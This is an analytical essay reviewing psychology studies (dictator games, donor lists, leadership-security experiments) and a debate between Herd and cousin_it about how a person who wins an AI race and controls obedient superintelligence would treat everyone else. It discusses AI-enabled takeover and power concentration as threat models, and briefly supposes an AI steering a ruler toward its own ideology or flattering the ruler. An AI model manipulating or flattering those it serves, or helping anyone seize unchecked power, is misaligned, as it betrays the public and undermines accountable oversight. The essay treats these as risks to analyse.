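The dictator game had 250 online participants, all in Britain. The researchers called it an "economic exchange game" so that people who like to dominate would not react to the word "dictator". Each participant first divided £3 with a stranger. They were then the recipient for two rounds and got nothing, supposedly because two earlier participants had kept everything. Finally, they divided another £3 with someone new. The researchers had invented the two earlier participants and explained this afterwards.

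Participants gave an average of 106 pence in the first round and 73 pence after getting nothing twice. Over both rounds, a dominance motive one standard deviation stronger was associated with giving 0.14 standard deviations less (p = 0.026). In the first round alone, it was associated with giving 0.11 standard deviations less, which could easily be chance (p = 0.132).

The difference between the two rounds was well within chance (p = 0.226), so the data don't support the conclusion that people who like to dominate are stingy only after someone has slighted them. A simpler explanation is that the effect is small and a single round with 250 people was not enough to detect it. In the first round, the leadership motive had a slightly more negative estimate than the dominance motive (−0.12), so the evidence linking dominance in particular to stinginess depends on combining the rounds.

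The prestige motive had no measurable effect on giving. Suessenbach and colleagues had predicted a small increase, but they were not surprised, because people can't win admiration for gifts that can't be traced to them.

People gave 33 pence less on average after getting nothing twice, and about 11 pence less if their dominance motive was one standard deviation higher. Everyone played the rounds in the same order, so repetition may explain some of the 33-pence drop, but recent bad treatment seems to have mattered more than a fairly large difference in motive. People who have just been through a bitter contest may share less for reasons that have little to do with their character.

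### A list of top donors

People who want admiration have more reason to be generous when others can see it. Suessenbach and colleagues tested this on 550 full-time employees in Britain who had each earned £1.20 for filling in a survey. The participants picked one of three humanitarian charities and could give it any share of their pay, in steps of 10 percent. Before deciding, they saw a list of 15 top donors, with names and locations, and they could ask to appear on it. The donors were fictitious. The researchers changed the list after 4, 15 and 25 seconds to make the places look worth competing for. In the end 138 people gave something and 412 gave nothing. (The researchers then paid everyone in full, and no money went to the charities.)

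They had also planned a private version, identical except that it had no list. Their preregistered plan was to recruit first for the public version, until either the data strongly supported a model containing all three motives or they reached 550 people, the most they could afford. "Strongly" meant that the data had to be six times as likely under that model as under each of two others, one with no motives and one without prestige.

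They reached 550 without that support. By then, the data were more than three times as likely under the simpler models in both comparisons. The researchers stopped there and never recruited anyone for the private version.

Without a private version of the charity appeal, we can't tell whether people with a strong prestige motive gave because they had an audience or would have given just as readily in secret. The dictator game was private, but it differs from a charity appeal in too many other ways to serve as the comparison.

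Because of the missing version, the researchers also could not run all their planned analyses. They then ran some they had not planned, such as separating the decision to give from the amount given. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern that is only chance, and Suessenbach and colleagues say that their donation results are only exploratory.

The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each motive, with the other two held constant. An asterisk marks results that the researchers could distinguish from zero.

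| Outcome | Dominance motive | Prestige motive | Leadership motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given in the dictator game, first round | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Money given in the dictator game, both rounds | −0.14* | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Amount donated in public | −0.12* | 0.04 | 0.09* |
| Whether people donated at all (in different units) | −0.25* | 0.25* | 0.17 |
| How helpful people said they were, in another survey | −0.17* | 0.09 | 0.36* |

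The leadership result for the amount donated only just qualifies, since its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.18. Among the 138 donors, no motive predicted how much they gave. The dominance motive predicted donations only when the researchers held the other motives constant, not when they tested it alone.

People with a stronger prestige motive were more likely to give something but did not clearly give more. Suessenbach and colleagues suggest that a small gift may earn most of the reputation that a large one would. It may also be enough for people to feel that they are good. In surveys of 939 people, those with a stronger prestige motive claimed stronger moral concerns of all five kinds measured, including harm and fairness, but the motive only weakly predicted generous behavior.

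The suggestion is somewhat plausible because the donor list showed names but not amounts. A similar winner of an AI race might make one conspicuous gift and then lose interest. This is speculation from a task with £1.20 at stake, but it is a reason to look at how much of their fortune someone gives away, not just whether they give.

### How much less would a dominant winner give?

Suppose an AI race selected for people with a strong dominance motive, and the winner's was two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 percent of people's. Based on the dictator game estimate, the winner would give 0.28 standard deviations less than the average person (2 × 0.14). One standard deviation of giving was about 77 pence over the two rounds, so the winner would give about 68 pence of each £3 instead of 89. If gifts followed a bell curve, the winner would still be more generous than 39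 percent of people.

The estimate for whether people donated needs a different calculation. Models of yes-or-no choices usually work in log-odds, and the example assumes that this one does. The odds of donating were 138 to 412, or 0.335. Two standard deviations of dominance motive change them as follows:

0.335 × e^(−0.25 × 2) = 0.203

Odds of 0.203 correspond to a chance of 0.203 ÷ 1.203, or about 17 percent, compared with 25 percent for the average participant. (If the model used the main alternative scale, called probit, the figure would be about 12 percent.)

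The result depends on how strongly the contest selects for the motive:

| Winner's dominance motive, in standard deviations above average | Change in dictator game giving, in standard deviations | Average gift from £3 | Chance of donating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89p | 25% |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 85p | 23% |
| 1 | −0.14 | 78p | 21% |
| 2 | −0.28 | 68p | 17% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 57p | 14% |

The second row uses the largest gap in self-rated dominance that the studies of cheating found between people with and without power. If ordinary promotion selects for the dominance motive about that strongly, it would make almost no difference to giving.

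These figures are for an unusual person, one with a strong dominance motive but only average prestige and leadership motives. The three motives tend to go together, so someone who strongly wants to coerce others often wants admiration and responsibility too. On the same estimates, a person two standard deviations above average in all three would donate almost exactly the average amount (−0.24 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.02) and would be more likely than average to give something. In the dictator game, the same person would give 0.30 standard deviations less than average. A contest that rewarded all three motives might therefore produce a winner who is about as generous as other people in public and a little less generous in private.

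None of these results can be applied to rulers or people with vast fortunes. The average player gave away 30 percent of the £3, but nobody would predict from this that the average person would give a stranger 30 percent of a trillion dollars. The standard deviation of giving was a matter of pence among people in an online survey, and the spread among people who control a large share of the world's wealth is unknown and could be enormous. The calculation also assumes that a linear trend continues to extremes where the researchers had very few participants. Finally, the players were sharing a small windfall from a researcher, whereas a founder may have built a fortune over decades, have plans for it and regard most requests for a share as mistaken.

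Wealth could also make people more helpful. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* describes a meta-analysis by Junhui Wu and colleagues of 471 studies from 60 societies, with more than 2.3 million participants. Higher social class went with slightly more helpful behavior. One explanation is that people with more resources can help more easily. But the studies compare ordinary social classes, so they are not a much better guide to how a trillionaire would behave than the £3 game.

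A ruler can also withhold things that matter more than money. They might give every citizen a generous income and still allow no one else a say in how the country is run. Dictator games don't measure whether people would share power, because the receiver never has a say.

### Which motive goes with promotion

The worked example applies only if a contest favors the dominance motive. Suessenbach and colleagues looked for signs of this in ordinary jobs. They surveyed 278 full-time employees in the United States and the 550 British employees from the donation task. Each person answered 11 yes-or-no questions about their influence at work, such as whether anyone reported to them, and the number of yes answers was their job rank.

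Only the leadership motive predicted rank once the researchers held the other motives constant. For each additional standard deviation of leadership motive, people gave about 35 percent more yes answers in the United States and 48 percent more in Britain. The dominance and prestige motives changed the number by less than 10 percent, and neither effect was statistically significant. In Britain, the dominance motive had a small correlation with rank when tested alone (0.17), but the other motives accounted for it.

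If promotion selects for a motive, it seems to select for the leadership motive, which went with slightly larger public donations and with more self-reported helping. This agrees with the 14-year study of careers, in which disagreeable people did not get ahead. But the leadership motive does not guarantee generosity. In the anonymous game it went with slightly less giving, if anything, and Suessenbach and colleagues think that people with this motive give when it feels like taking responsibility for a group.

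Unlike the career study, the survey measured motives and rank at the same time, so people may have come to enjoy leading after being promoted. The 11 questions also treat running a shop and running a large company as fairly similar, and they can't show what it takes to get from one to the other.

### People who think they deserve their rank

How winners explain their victory may matter more than their motives. Nicholas Hays and Steven Blader ran six studies on this in 2016, with more than 1,200 participants. According to *Does social status affect generosity?* (Henion and Hays, 2016), people with high status were less generous if they felt they had earned it and more generous if they felt they had not. Status here means other people's respect, which makes it close to prestige, whereas power means control over resources.

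The Association for Psychological Science's *Entitled at the Top* describes two of the studies. One followed 255 business students who worked in 51 teams for six months on projects for real clients. At the start and after three months, the students reported how willing they were to help and how important they were to the team's success. At three months they also rated how much respect and prominence each teammate had. Higher status went with more generosity among students whose status seemed undeserved, and with less among those whose status seemed deserved.

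That study relied on students' own reports of how helpful they were, and someone who feels like a fraud may exaggerate. The other study, by Hays and Blader, measured what people did. They gave 339 college students a fake test of business aptitude and randomly assigned them to high-status or low-status roles in a business exercise. Some students were told that their role matched their score. Others were told that they had scored lower than their teammates but would get the higher-ranking role anyway. Each student then divided 100 points, which could be exchanged for lottery tickets, among themselves and two teammates. Students in high-status roles gave their teammates significantly less if they believed they had earned the role.

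The researchers assigned the roles at random, so this is evidence that position itself has an effect. The students differed in what the researchers had told them about how they got their roles. Hays and Blader think that people who feel they get more respect than they deserve give more to make things fairer, while people who feel they deserve their respect see nothing to correct.

The design allows another explanation. Students with an undeserved role had also learned that their teammates had outscored them, while students with a deserved role believed they had done well. The generous students may therefore have been rewarding more capable teammates, whatever they thought of their own position. The researchers had also given them the undeserved role, and a person who benefits from someone else's mistake may feel awkward about it in a way that a person who schemed for the same job does not.

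Hays and Blader also connect their results to high-status chief executives, who they say tend to exaggerate their value to their companies and take more pay while putting less effort into the company's goals. They point out that people often use generosity to gain status, so they may become less generous once they have it. This mechanism is different from feeling deserving, and it would affect people who rise through prestige more than people who rise through fear, because those seeking prestige have more reason to be generous on the way up.

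Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Social status and prosocial behavior* (2023), two players contributed effort to a joint project. One proposed how much each should contribute, and the other made the final decision but had to pay to change the proposal. Players either earned their status or received it at random. High-status players were less selfish than low-status ones, and in particular they contributed more effort when they made the final decision. The paper's explanation is that high rank gives people a sense of responsibility.

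The difference may come from the task. People dividing a prize, such as the lottery points, can easily see a larger share as fair if they feel deserving. A joint project requires work, and people who take pride in their rank may work hard to live up to it. The winner of an AI race would face both kinds of decision, and might work hard for humanity while keeping most of the proceeds.

### Power compared with respect

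People with high status often have power too, so it is hard to tell which affects giving. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*. They chose helpful acts that would not improve a person's reputation or might even damage it, so that people could not be helping to look good.

| Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
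|---|---|---|
| 824, across several experiments | People in high-power and high-status roles | Those with power were more likely to help or prevent harm at the expense of their reputation |
| 150 | How much power and status people felt they had, and what they gave in an anonymous dictator game | More perceived power went with giving more, and more perceived status with giving less |
| 1,135 | Status on Twitter and how soon people spoke up to help others | Those with higher status took longer |

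A respected person may hesitate to defend someone unpopular because doing so could damage their reputation, while a powerful person can withstand some disapproval. This finding suggests that people who depend on respect may help less when helping is unpopular, which is a reason to doubt that a winner with prestige would be more generous than a dominant one.

But the experiments put status at a disadvantage by design. If Hadar and colleagues had chosen acts that bring applause, high-status people might well have done more of them. Giving in the dictator game was anonymous, so that result does not depend on reputation. But it is a correlation among only 150 people, and it may be that generous people feel more powerful.

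The result also seems to conflict with the British dictator game, in which people who wanted to dominate gave less. But wanting power is different from feeling that one has it. Someone who craves control may never feel they have enough, and someone with little interest in coercion may feel quite secure.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant effect on helping overall. The effect varied with how visible the helpful act was and with the kind of appeal people received. This larger body of evidence doesn't support the simple claim that powerful people become more selfish, which Henion and Hays (2016) reported as the finding of earlier research.

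Who receives the help may matter too. *Interactive effects of power and donation target on charitable giving* reports two studies in which high power reduced donations to a specific person but increased donations to a charitable organization. The difference depended on how distant people felt from those in need. A powerful AI executive might therefore turn down an individual's plea but write a large check to a foundation, and an observer who saw only one of these decisions would misjudge how generous the executive is.

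It is less clear how people behave when they have power but no respect, which is roughly the position of a winner whom others merely fear. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* found, in a survey of 78 American employees and an experiment with 142 people, that powerful people helped less if they lacked status. Among people without power, status made no such difference. This suggests that respect makes the powerful more helpful, whereas Hadar and colleagues found that status went with less giving. The studies measured different kinds of help, and the samples behind these conflicting results are small.

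### A winner convinced of having earned the prize

The winner of an AI race will have good reasons to feel deserving. They will probably have worked for years, taken risks that others refused and beaten very capable rivals. If the lottery-point experiment's result applies here, they would keep more than an equally successful person who credited luck.

This complicates the expectation that people who rise through prestige share more. An admired scientist has better grounds than a bully for thinking their own rank is fair, and years of praise would reinforce that belief. The scientist might be more generous than the bully throughout the race and still feel, at the end, that they deserve the winnings.

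A bully may feel just as deserving, though with less justification. In a survey of 400 people by Suessenbach and colleagues, the dominance, prestige and leadership motives all correlated at 0.55 to 0.58 with the admiration-seeking side of narcissism. The side that involves putting other people down correlated much more strongly with the dominance motive (0.64) than with prestige (0.31) or leadership (0.16). So people who badly want any kind of power tend to think highly of themselves, and those who want to dominate also tend to think little of their rivals. Both tendencies make it easier for people to believe they deserved to win.

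Winners can also see the same victory as something other people gave them. Gobel, Choi and Uchida (2025), in *Entrusted power enhances psychological other-orientation and altruistic behavioural tendencies*, ran three studies with 926 participants. People who believed that others had entrusted them with power were better at taking other people's perspectives and more inclined to act unselfishly than people who saw their power as a personal achievement. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, add that the studies combined surveys and experiments, and that the pattern appeared in both Japan and the United States. They suggest reminding powerful people of their obligations.

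The head of an AI company could truthfully credit much of its success to their own leadership, or to employees, investors, earlier researchers and the millions of people whose writing trained the models. Which explanation the leader believes may depend on the people around them. Employees and directors who can still say no regularly remind the leader that the position comes from others. An AI-enabled takeover could remove that reminder, and a ruler who had needed very little help would have some reason to see the power as a personal achievement.

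Believing that their rank was undeserved made students in the experiment generous. Someone who seized power illegally may not respond the same way, because they may think they deserve their position. In the gradual takeover that Davidson described, each step seems justified to the person taking it. By the end, that person may sincerely feel that they have saved the country and that it owes them something.

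A leader's words are a poor guide to which story they believe. *Power shapes power construal* reports three studies in which people in powerful positions tended to describe power as a way of serving others, which the article calls a "prosocial gloss". This tendency was linked to entitlement, a feeling of deserving more than other people. The winner of an AI race who announces that advanced AI belongs to all of humanity may be promising to share it, or may feel uniquely entitled to decide what humanity needs.

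## Whether a secure position makes a leader more generous

A winner who feels entitled to keep what they won may still change over decades in power. Seth Herd, who doubts that takeovers reliably select for ruthless people, argued in August 2026 that the change would usually be for the better. He thinks competing for power makes people worse, and that people blame power itself because no ruler in history has been free of that competition. He expects that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would gradually become kinder. This is a position effect, but in the opposite direction from the familiar one, in which power makes people worse.

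He developed the argument in his debate with cousin_it. They exchanged and revised their statements for about ten rounds over a month, and still disagreed when they published.

### Why safety might make a ruler kinder

Herd assumes that most people, including most of those psychologists would class as psychopaths, wish others more good than harm. He guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic toward others in general.

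He also thinks people's circumstances shape how they behave and, over time, their character. Many monarchs knew that if they lost the throne, they and their families might be tortured and killed. His longest example is late Russian serfdom, though he says he knows the period only from questioning AI models. He concludes that the nobles were mostly selfish, rarely sadistic, and often at their worst when facing financial ruin. Rulers also did harm because people lied to them. One Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not have to fear rebels or depend on anyone's labor, and could get accurate information from it.

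Such a ruler could also help people at almost no cost. Suppose the ruler owns an economy that has grown to g times its present size, and gives everyone else a share s of what it produces. Together, the others get more than the whole world produces today if

s × g > 1

If the economy has grown a thousandfold, strangers will be richer than they are now if they receive anything above a tenth of 1 percent of it. A ruler who cared only slightly about them could therefore make them much richer. But the ruler has to care at least a little, and this calculation covers only goods, not a say in how the world is run.

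Finally, Herd expects rulers' views to keep changing. They would hear critics call them tyrants and buffoons, ask the AI whether the critics had a point, and have centuries to think about the answer. He guesses that most would end up wanting other people to be free and happy, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

Herd estimates that if one person controls superintelligence for as long as they like, there is a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a truly horrible ruler. By "good" he means that the people living in that future would mostly approve of it, as would thoughtful people today. The estimates concern the long run, and he accepts that the transition could be rough. He calls his guesses too unreliable to bet the future on and would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

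The two ranges add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for a future that is merely disappointing. Herd thinks lasting mediocrity is unlikely because a ruler would eventually get bored or curious. But he also lists rulers who erase cultures or hold back moral progress among the risks, and he gives little reason to put the chance of such a future at practically zero.

### The same king in Belgium and the Congo

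Both writers discuss Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. The comparison is useful because it involves only one man, so a difference in character can't explain the difference in treatment. According to cousin_it, Leopold treated the Congolese worse because he had far more power over them. Herd points to the rubber trade, which gave him a reason to exploit them. Leopold had both more power and more reason to exploit people in the Congo than in Belgium, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

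A better test would be a ruler with total power over people who had nothing he wanted. cousin_it suggests the early United States and Native Americans, whose labor it did not need. But the settlers wanted their land, as Herd notes. Another critic of Herd's view argues that power makes people sadistic, citing Robespierre. Robespierre governed during a war and a revolution and died on the guillotine, so he is a better example of the effects of insecurity.

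### Leaders who could lose their place

Unlike historians, experimenters can decide at random whether a leader's position is safe. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) did this in five experiments on when leaders put their own power ahead of their group.

Maner and Case describe the usual design. Some participants learned that they would lead a small group, direct its work, evaluate the other members and decide how much to pay them. The researchers told some of these leaders that the roles were fixed, and others that the roles might change depending on performance. In a comparison group, all members had equal authority and would split the pay evenly. In several of the experiments, the researchers then mentioned, as if in passing, that one member was especially good at the task. This member could help the group most but was also most likely to replace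 the leader.

Mead and Maner ran three more experiments in *On keeping your enemies close* (2012), and Case and Maner ran another six between 2014 and 2016. The table shows what leaders with a strong dominance motive did when they could lose their position.

| Experiments | Decision | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maner and Mead | How many useful clues to give the group | Kept back most of the best clues |
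| Maner and Mead | Which member to send away | Sent away the skilled member and kept one described as inept |
| Maner and Mead | Who should do what in a puzzle task | Gave the skilled member a stopwatch to time the others |
| Mead and Maner | Where to work | Stayed close to the skilled member, though working apart would have helped the group |
| Case and Maner, 2014 | How members should communicate and work together | Isolated the skilled member, or chose a partner that person would probably dislike |
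| Case and Maner, 2016 | Which task to assign | Gave a difficult math task to a student of literature and creative writing |

Leaders with the same motive did none of this when their position was safe. Leaders with a strong prestige motive didn't do it whether their position was safe or not. They gave the skilled member an important role and encouraged the others to get to know that person, even though they could have lost the leadership as a result. Maner and Mead stress that in most cases leaders did what was best for the group.

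Maner and Case report the direction of these results but seldom their size. In one experiment by Mead and Maner, leaders with a strong dominance motive placed their chair about 5 inches from the skilled partner's, compared with about 25 inches when the two had equal rank. The more threatened they felt, the closer they sat. The difference is large, but it is only a difference in seating distance. Without sizes for the other experiments, it is hard to say how much damage the leaders were willing to do.

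The questionnaire is another reason for caution, because its dominance items include enjoying authority and liking to give orders. Suessenbach and colleagues counted a liking for directing others as part of the leadership motive, and people with a stronger leadership motive reported helping more. Some of the leaders who sabotaged their groups may therefore have wanted to be in charge without particularly wanting to coerce anyone.

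### Facing a rival group

When Maner and Mead told some leaders that their group was competing against another one, those with a strong dominance motive stopped sidelining the skilled member and felt less threatened by that person. In a further experiment, leaders came to see a talented member as friendly and cooperative.

Herd's claim that competition corrupts people needs a distinction here. Competition for the leader's own position made leaders with a strong dominance motive worse. Competition between groups made the same kind of leader better, at least toward their own group. (The researchers did not measure how leaders treated the rivals.)

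Competing for a leadership post that was still open also caused harm. Maner and Case describe studies in which the group had no leader yet and any member might become one. Participants with a strong dominance motive spread negative gossip about other members and disrupted their communication. They also preferred an unstable hierarchy, although the researchers had told them a stable one would work better. This fits the first half of Herd's claim well, since these people behaved badly before they had any power.

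If the results apply to AI companies, a brilliant deputy is safest while a rival laboratory looks dangerous. Once the company has won, the chief executive no longer needs the deputy to beat the rival and may start to see the deputy as a potential successor. Winning the race could therefore make a dominant leader treat close colleagues worse, unless the leader's position was secure by then.

### How far the experiments support Herd

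Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does, which is close to Herd's view. The experiments support this. People with a strong dominance motive are among the most worrying candidates for unchecked power, yet a promise that their position was safe was enough to keep them from harming their groups.

In these experiments, secure leaders behaved about as well as participants in groups where everyone was equal. Security removed a reason to do harm, but there is no sign that it made leaders kinder. The results therefore don't support Herd's claim that secure power makes people better, which would require secure leaders to behave better than people with no special power.

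Secure leaders also had nothing to gain from holding back a skilled member, so they gave nothing up by helping the group. Leaders controlled the other members' pay, and how they divided it would measure generosity more directly, but Maner and Case report only how leaders ran the tasks. Everyone who benefited belonged to the leader's own group, so the experiments are no evidence that security makes leaders generous to outsiders.

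The security in these experiments was also very limited. A leader with a fixed role could not lose it during the session, but still had to follow the researchers' instructions and had no power over anyone afterwards. One session is too short to test whether character improves over decades.

Security might even do harm by making leaders less cautious. In a 2007 experiment by Maner and others, participants played a game that measures risk-taking. Leaders who could lose their position became especially cautious if they had strong dominance or prestige motives. When their position was safe, leaders took relatively large risks whatever their motives. Boldness is useful in a company with competitors, but a ruler whose mistakes nobody could undo might do more good by being cautious.

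Other research suggests that holding power can change people for the worse. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a study in which Nicole Mead, who also worked on the leadership experiments, and her colleagues measured the testosterone of 206 people. They told everyone that they had achieved the best score on a leadership test, but told only half that they would be the boss in a group task. Since everyone received the same praise, any difference between the two halves came from the position. According to PsyPost, people with high testosterone became more exploitative and felt more entitled when they had power. Mead doesn't know why, but suspects that these feelings help people protect their power. If so, complete security might make the feelings unnecessary, which would fit Herd's theory. PsyPost's *Power can corrupt even the honest, study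 finds* (2014) reports research by John Antonakis and colleagues that suggests a broader danger, because honest people went wrong too.

Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* offers a third possibility, that power mostly frees people to act as they already wanted to. Students who had just recalled having power said they would need less information to choose a roommate or a car. In another experiment, people who felt powerful were quicker to interrupt someone who disagreed with them. On this view, security would not make a ruler kinder or crueler, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on who won.

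### Leaders who want to be liked

In the experiments on insecure leaders, people with a strong prestige motive look like ideal leaders, but their need for other people's approval gives them weaknesses of their own.

In a study described by Maner and Case, leaders with a strong prestige motive kept to their first judgment when they made decisions in private, but dropped it and followed the group's opinion when their subordinates were watching. Maner and Case suspect that such leaders would also struggle to lay people off or give honest criticism. Maner's *Publications* page lists two later papers on the same problem, one from 2018 whose title refers to prestige-oriented leaders who "prioritize popularity over performance", and one from 2021 on leaders who are overly alert to subtle signs of disapproval. In Stone's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams*, Maner says there is preliminary evidence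 that these leaders will undermine their group's goals to keep their subordinates' respect.

An AI company head with this weakness might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous product that customers loved. They might also share with whoever was watching, whether that was the whole world or a few hundred colleagues and wealthy friends.

Herd's kind of security would do little for a leader who craves admiration. An army of machines can protect a ruler's life and property, but people can stop respecting the ruler at any time, so a leader who is physically safe could still constantly feel insecure.

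### Comfort, admiration and flattery

One commenter on the debate argued that even a secure ruler might try to control culture and opinion to stay admired, since many people today are physically safe yet worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agreed that social worries would remain, but thought them much milder than the fear of being tortured to death. He also thought the easiest way for a ruler to win approval would be to give people what they want.

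That reply is reasonable for physical cruelty, but the leadership experiments are evidence against part of it. Nobody in them faced torture, poverty or even embarrassment outside the laboratory, yet the prospect of losing a temporary role was enough to make some leaders sabotage their own groups. So it isn't safe to assume that a ruler with only social worries would behave well.

Another commenter doubted that comfortable people improve. They argued that moral progress usually takes hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people endure more often out of necessity than because they have decided to become better. They compared the ruler to a three-year-old whose every wish is granted by an AI and who faces only the challenges they ask for. Such a child would probably not grow into a good adult, and an adult with the same powers might stop growing too. A ruler could ask the AI for moral guidance,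 but depending on how its developers had built it, the AI might steer the ruler toward Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology of its own design.

Herd relies on time here. He thinks few people would choose a bad or boring future and never change their minds. The commenter replied that a ruler might make some other, irreversible choice first. Suppose a ruler has a 0.1 percent chance each day of asking the AI to help everyone flourish. The chance of asking at least once in ten years is

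1 − 0.999^3650 ≈ 0.97

But suppose there is also a 0.2 percent chance each day that the ruler makes a request that rules this out for good, such as a change to the ruler's own mind. The chance that the good request comes first is then

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33

However long the ruler lives, the chance of a good outcome never rises above one in three. The numbers are invented, but they show that Herd's argument depends on good choices being likelier than irreversible bad ones, not just on a long reign.

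In response, Herd fell back on a simpler argument. A ruler with ordinary values could just tell the AI to make life better for people, in as little detail as they liked, without becoming a better person or caring about moral philosophy. This version is easier to defend because it assumes only that the ruler has goodwill and that acting on it takes little effort. It also gives up the most distinctive part of the original claim, since an average person would already be kind and security would only make kindness easier.

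cousin_it doubts that people have enough goodwill for even this. If they were good enough by nature, there would be much less homelessness today, because rich societies could easily prevent it. Herd might answer that wealthy people and governments still compete with one another, and that no one can end homelessness with a single command. Still, many people are already so rich that they could help thousands of strangers without noticing the cost, and low cost has not been enough to make all of them do it.

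A ruler might also help people in ways they hate. cousin_it imagines a ruler who sincerely wants to do good and forces gay people into conversion therapy, or tries to remake human nature as the Soviet Union did. Or the ruler might create new beings and prefer them to us. If people couldn't refuse, their welfare would depend on the ruler's idea of what is good for them.

The two also disagree about whether AI would flatter rulers. cousin_it expects rulers to demand flattering AI, and cites the US government's attempt to remove Anthropic's limits on military use. But the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions, not more pleasant answers, and a general who wants an obedient AI may still want accurate intelligence. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would remember having asked. But he admits that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid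 people who raise painful questions, and that this habit could lead them to tell the AI to be agreeable.

### One ruler or many

Herd would not choose a single ruler over every alternative. He and cousin_it agree that it would be better not to build such AI, or to build AI that follows human morality and does not take orders from any one person. They disagree about whether, if neither happens, it would be worse for a few people to control obedient superintelligence or for many people to have their own powerful AI.

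Herd fears that people with such AI could invent new weapons or build still more powerful AI. Everyone else would then need a defense against every possible attack, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Only constant worldwide surveillance could prevent this, and whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid. He does not object to sharing today's models, or even the next generation's, and thinks doing so might make the world safer.

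cousin_it replies that defenses improve along with weapons. Someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and a police drone could shoot down an assassin's. cousin_it also argues that spreading power has usually helped the people affected, and points out that the famines that killed millions in India under British rule ended with independence. This is evidence about accountable government more than about weapons, so it doesn't answer Herd's worry that one attacker might be enough.

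The disagreement is partly about why powerful people share. Herd thinks they share when they feel safe enough to act on the kindness they already have, while cousin_it thinks they share when other people can make trouble for them. Herd's account fits the finding that insecure leaders sabotaged their groups, and cousin_it's fits the "Big Man" model, in which leaders had less reason to be generous once followers had little to offer. Complete security would remove both the ruler's fear and everyone else's leverage, so the ruler's own wishes would decide the result.

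### Would a race winner ever feel secure?

Winning an AI race would not bring this kind of security right away. A rival might be only months behind, key employees could leave, and a government could step in, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to shut off two of its models in an evening. Herd expects the leaders of a race to sabotage other projects on the advice of their own AI. On his theory, this kind of competition makes people worse, and the winner would reach safety only after an unusually intense period of it. He hopes centuries of safety would undo the damage, but the winner might make the most important decisions in the first few months.

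*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition. In its example, a US military research agency builds the first superintelligence, and the president cannot stop the head of the training program from seizing power. If the paper is right, someone would eventually be secure, but it might not be the person who won the race. Until it was clear whom the AI obeyed, a president or chief executive would have good reason to fear their own technical staff. Like the leaders in the experiments, they would have a skilled subordinate who could replace them.

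A winner's security also depends on how they rose. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024) found in *Banding together to avoid exploitation* that dominant leaders provoke collective moral opposition from their followers, while leaders who rely on prestige do not. A winner who rose through intimidation would therefore have more enemies to worry about, and might respond by weakening capable people and provoking more opposition. An admired winner would have less to fear from followers, at least at first.

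With a powerful enough AI, a ruler might be able to ignore all such opposition. *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could produce states more stable than any earlier totalitarian state and unaccountable to their citizens. But the ruler might still not feel safe. In the experiments, leaders believed their position was secure because a researcher with authority over everyone told them so. An absolute ruler has no one above them to give that assurance. They would have to ask the AI, and a suspicious ruler would wonder whether it was loyal or someone had tampered with it.

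People who badly want rank may assume that they could lose it. In another of the 2007 experiments, researchers put participants in charge of a group and let them bet some of the $5 they had earned on how well they would do at a mental task. The researchers didn't say whether leaders could lose their position. Leaders with weak dominance and prestige motives bet more than participants who were given equal rank with one another, as people with power often do. Leaders with strong motives bet less, which suggests that they were protecting their position even though nobody had threatened it.

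Herd thinks a small group would be safer than a single ruler, because its members could outvote one who was truly cruel. But they would also have to live with colleagues who might turn on them. He therefore adds the condition that the AI be built so that no member could gain from a power struggle. Its developers would have to do this before anyone took control, while they were still racing to finish first.
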